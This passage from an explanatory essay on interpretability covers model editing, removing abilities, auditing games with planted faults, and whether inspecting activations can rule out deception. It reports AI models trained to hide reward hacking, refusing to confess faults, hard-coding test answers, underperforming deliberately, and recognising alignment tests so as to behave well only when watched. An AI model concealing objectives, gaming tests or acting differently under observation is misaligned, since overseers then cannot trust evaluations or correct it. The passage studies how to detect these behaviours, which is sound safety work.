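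In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this map shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME adds one component of the form *uv*ᵀ to the output weights of a single MLP. An edit that raises the false answer's probability from *p* to *p*′ scores (*p*′ − *p*)/(1 − *p*), so a score of 1 means complete success.

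ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are largest in the early layers. For individual facts, the effect was often largest in other layers, such as layers 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 worked about equally well regardless. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

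Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Averaged over all these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation. The tracing effect could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

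Hase and colleagues' explanation is that a model accumulates information about a fact over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, and a second layer adds nothing. Editing the second layer to add −5 turns the lead into −2, although the first layer still stores the fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages it. The inactive pathways that Makelov and colleagues later described may also explain why edits work in unexpected places.

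A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the inspector has found where a fact is stored. Tracing still had some value for editing, because it drew attention to the MLPs at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiments covered short factual sentences in two models, neither larger than GPT-J. More detailed explanations may be a better guide to editing. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped weight components, for example, they specified in advance which parts to change and how.

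### Removing an ability

Removing an ability requires more than changing one answer. The model has to lose the ability however it is prompted and keep its other abilities, and it should not regain the removed one after a little more training.

Removing one ability also damages others that share parts with it. When Wang deleted two directions that GPT-2 small needs for copying, the model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing fewer units would limit such damage but leave more of the ability's backups in place.

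An ability can also return quickly because the deletion removed only the last step. Suppose the early layers of a network compute a useful signal *s*, and one later weight *w* passes it on, so the output is *w* × *s*. Changing *w* from 1 to 0 removes the ability in any test of the output, but the early layers still compute *s*. If we then retrain *w* on examples where *s* is 1 and the output should be 1, the loss is (1 − *w*)², and with a step size of 0.1 each training step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten steps, *w* is back to 0.89. A network that had never learned to compute *s* would have needed far more training.

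Ordinary networks can also recover quickly, as VGG-19 did after Meyes and colleagues removed some of its filters. Their experiment did not target a particular ability, but it suggests that a test of removal should include some retraining, especially if other people will have the weights. Using sparse autoencoders to find better units has not solved the problem so far. Google DeepMind's team lists unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, among the tasks on which they did poorly.

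### Finding a planted fault

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a model and other teams try to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The planted objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and further training taught the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a similar exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and reports that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

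A game with four teams cannot show how much any one tool contributed, and nobody can replay it once the players know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it many more models to audit. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 faults each, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Some versions learned the fault from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained the versions not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

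The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the average success rate over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
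| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model, which writes many varied prompts and collects the answers. It had a larger effect than the techniques did, mainly because the auditor seldom used them well on its own. Without a helper, the auditor never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

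Honesty steering was one of five tools that used the model's internals. It adds to the activations a fixed vector computed from the difference between honest and dishonest responses. It caused some models to produce false admissions of faults, and the auditor wasted effort investigating them. The other four tools were another steering vector, sparse autoencoders, a method that converts intermediate activations directly into predicted tokens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

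Internal tools helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their fault from documents and received the milder training against confession. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool, compared with 86.6% for raw text completion with a helper. On models given the stronger training against confession, the internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than chat alone.

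How much the internal tools helped depended on the fault, which the averages don't show. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation. For the easiest version, the auditor found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features related to regulation and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the methods with a helper raised it to 15. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped find this fault. When the auditor had these models write user messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and this clue led the auditor to the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

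This failure may have occurred because three of the internal tools used activations from 50 general prompts, where a fault that appears only with certain users may leave little trace. Auditors who read activations still need to choose the right inputs. The auditor also had trouble interpreting good evidence. In models that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

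The comparison does not settle whether questioning is better than inspection in general. None of the tools ablated units or traced a circuit, and a stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use internal evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite a study in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training and inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than prompting-based methods did. This advantage requires a copy of the model from before the fault.

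Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary considerably with how researchers planted the fault, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

### Faults that nobody planted

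The strongest case for internal inspection outside such games comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it. When they ran the tests again, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

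The researchers could intervene and count misaligned responses without explaining how the model recognised a test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that this simple form of steering worked better than more complex methods. However, the 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use. Subtracting a vector can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the vector's label, so the result needs a control with unrelated vectors of the same size, like the controls for ablation. Recognising a test also may not always improve behaviour. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

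Anthropic has continued to use internal evidence when it assesses new models. It described such work in the system card, or release report, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic searched the activations for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed these signs to see whether behaviour changed. According to another summary, *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic found that internal representations of positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also draws on both interpretability analyses and behavioural tests.

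OpenAI's account of December 2026 emphasises behaviour. It describes fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Its examples from the system cards for GPT-6.2 include whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users or take destructive actions. Internal inspection may become a larger part of assessment. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. One is Goodfire, whose researchers are to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

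### Ruling out a fault

Finding a fault requires one successful search, but an inspector who finds nothing has to ask how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that before an audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such faults with probability *d*, the chance that the model has the fault despite a clean result is

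0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

The table gives three success rates from AuditBench for scale, followed by two higher ones. The 22.2% is the average over all tools for the hardest kind of model.

| Chance of finding the fault, if present | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

A clean result from even the best tool in AuditBench would only about halve the original 10%. In practice, a clean result is even weaker evidence, because every model in AuditBench had a fault and the auditor had ten guesses, so the benchmark does not show whether the auditor can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

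Repeating the audit helps less than a single audit's success rate suggests, because repeats can miss the same faults. If each of 16 audits independently had a 22.2% chance of finding a fault, all 16 would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a method that always finds the same half of all faults has a success rate of 50% however often the inspector repeats it. Repeated audits with the internal tools would still have missed the fault that none of those tools helped to find.

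Ablating units one at a time can also miss redundant units, like the six neurons for the word after "an", and even ablating groups can miss a dormant backup. Much of a model remains unexplained, as the low coverage of Shilov and colleagues' neuron communities showed. Amodei estimates that the 30 million features Anthropic found in one model are a small fraction of perhaps a billion or more. A fault could lie in the unexplained part, and the explained part may not be representative.

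Investigators could rule out one kind of failure in Thompson's evolved circuit without explaining what its parts did, because every pulse reset the whole circuit. Nobody has identified a comparable property of language models that would rule out a fault like deception.

### How much assurance to expect

Amodei hopes that inspection will eventually work like a brain scan and very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. His main argument is that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when tested. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also worried that AI might advance so quickly that even that schedule would be too slow.

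In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) accepts that a model's behaviour can mislead but argues that inspecting its internals has equally serious problems. The tools make errors, there is no correct answer to check them against, and proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception seems extremely hard. He asks whether an inspector would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability, and expects no current approach to reach it for systems far more intelligent than people, though he is less sure what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve.

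The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A scan that found 90% of faults would meet the goal of detecting most problems but fall far short of Nanda's standard. The positions differ mainly on whether progress will continue from detecting most problems to meeting that standard.

One reader of Nanda's essay proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations fall far short of this level even for the tiny parts of models they address. Running only part of a model can also make it worse. For example, the performance of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposed language model dropped considerably when they ran only the components that each token needed. The proposal also assumes that researchers understand the exact values a feature takes, which a label such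 as "Texas" leaves out.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against trying to explain models from their smallest parts upwards. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph a person can grasp. If that were possible, they argue, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. Compression also tends to drop rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they cite disappointing results from several methods. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random weights. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

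The argument from compression is a strong reason to doubt that a complete explanation of a network could fit in someone's head. It is a weaker objection to inspecting a network for a narrow task, because recognising one kind of fault may not require describing everything else. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which studies and manipulates patterns across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this kind of pattern, so it is evidence that looking inside models can be useful in practice, but it offers little support for analysing them neuron by neuron.

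Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, setting up situations that tempt it to misbehave, and inspecting its activations. How much this helps depends on whether the methods miss the same faults. If questioning misses 42% of faults and inspection misses 60%, the two together would miss about 25% if their failures were independent. If inspection found only faults that questioning also finds, they would still miss 42%. Each method's average success rate is the same in both cases, so a useful comparison would report which faults each method finds that the others miss.
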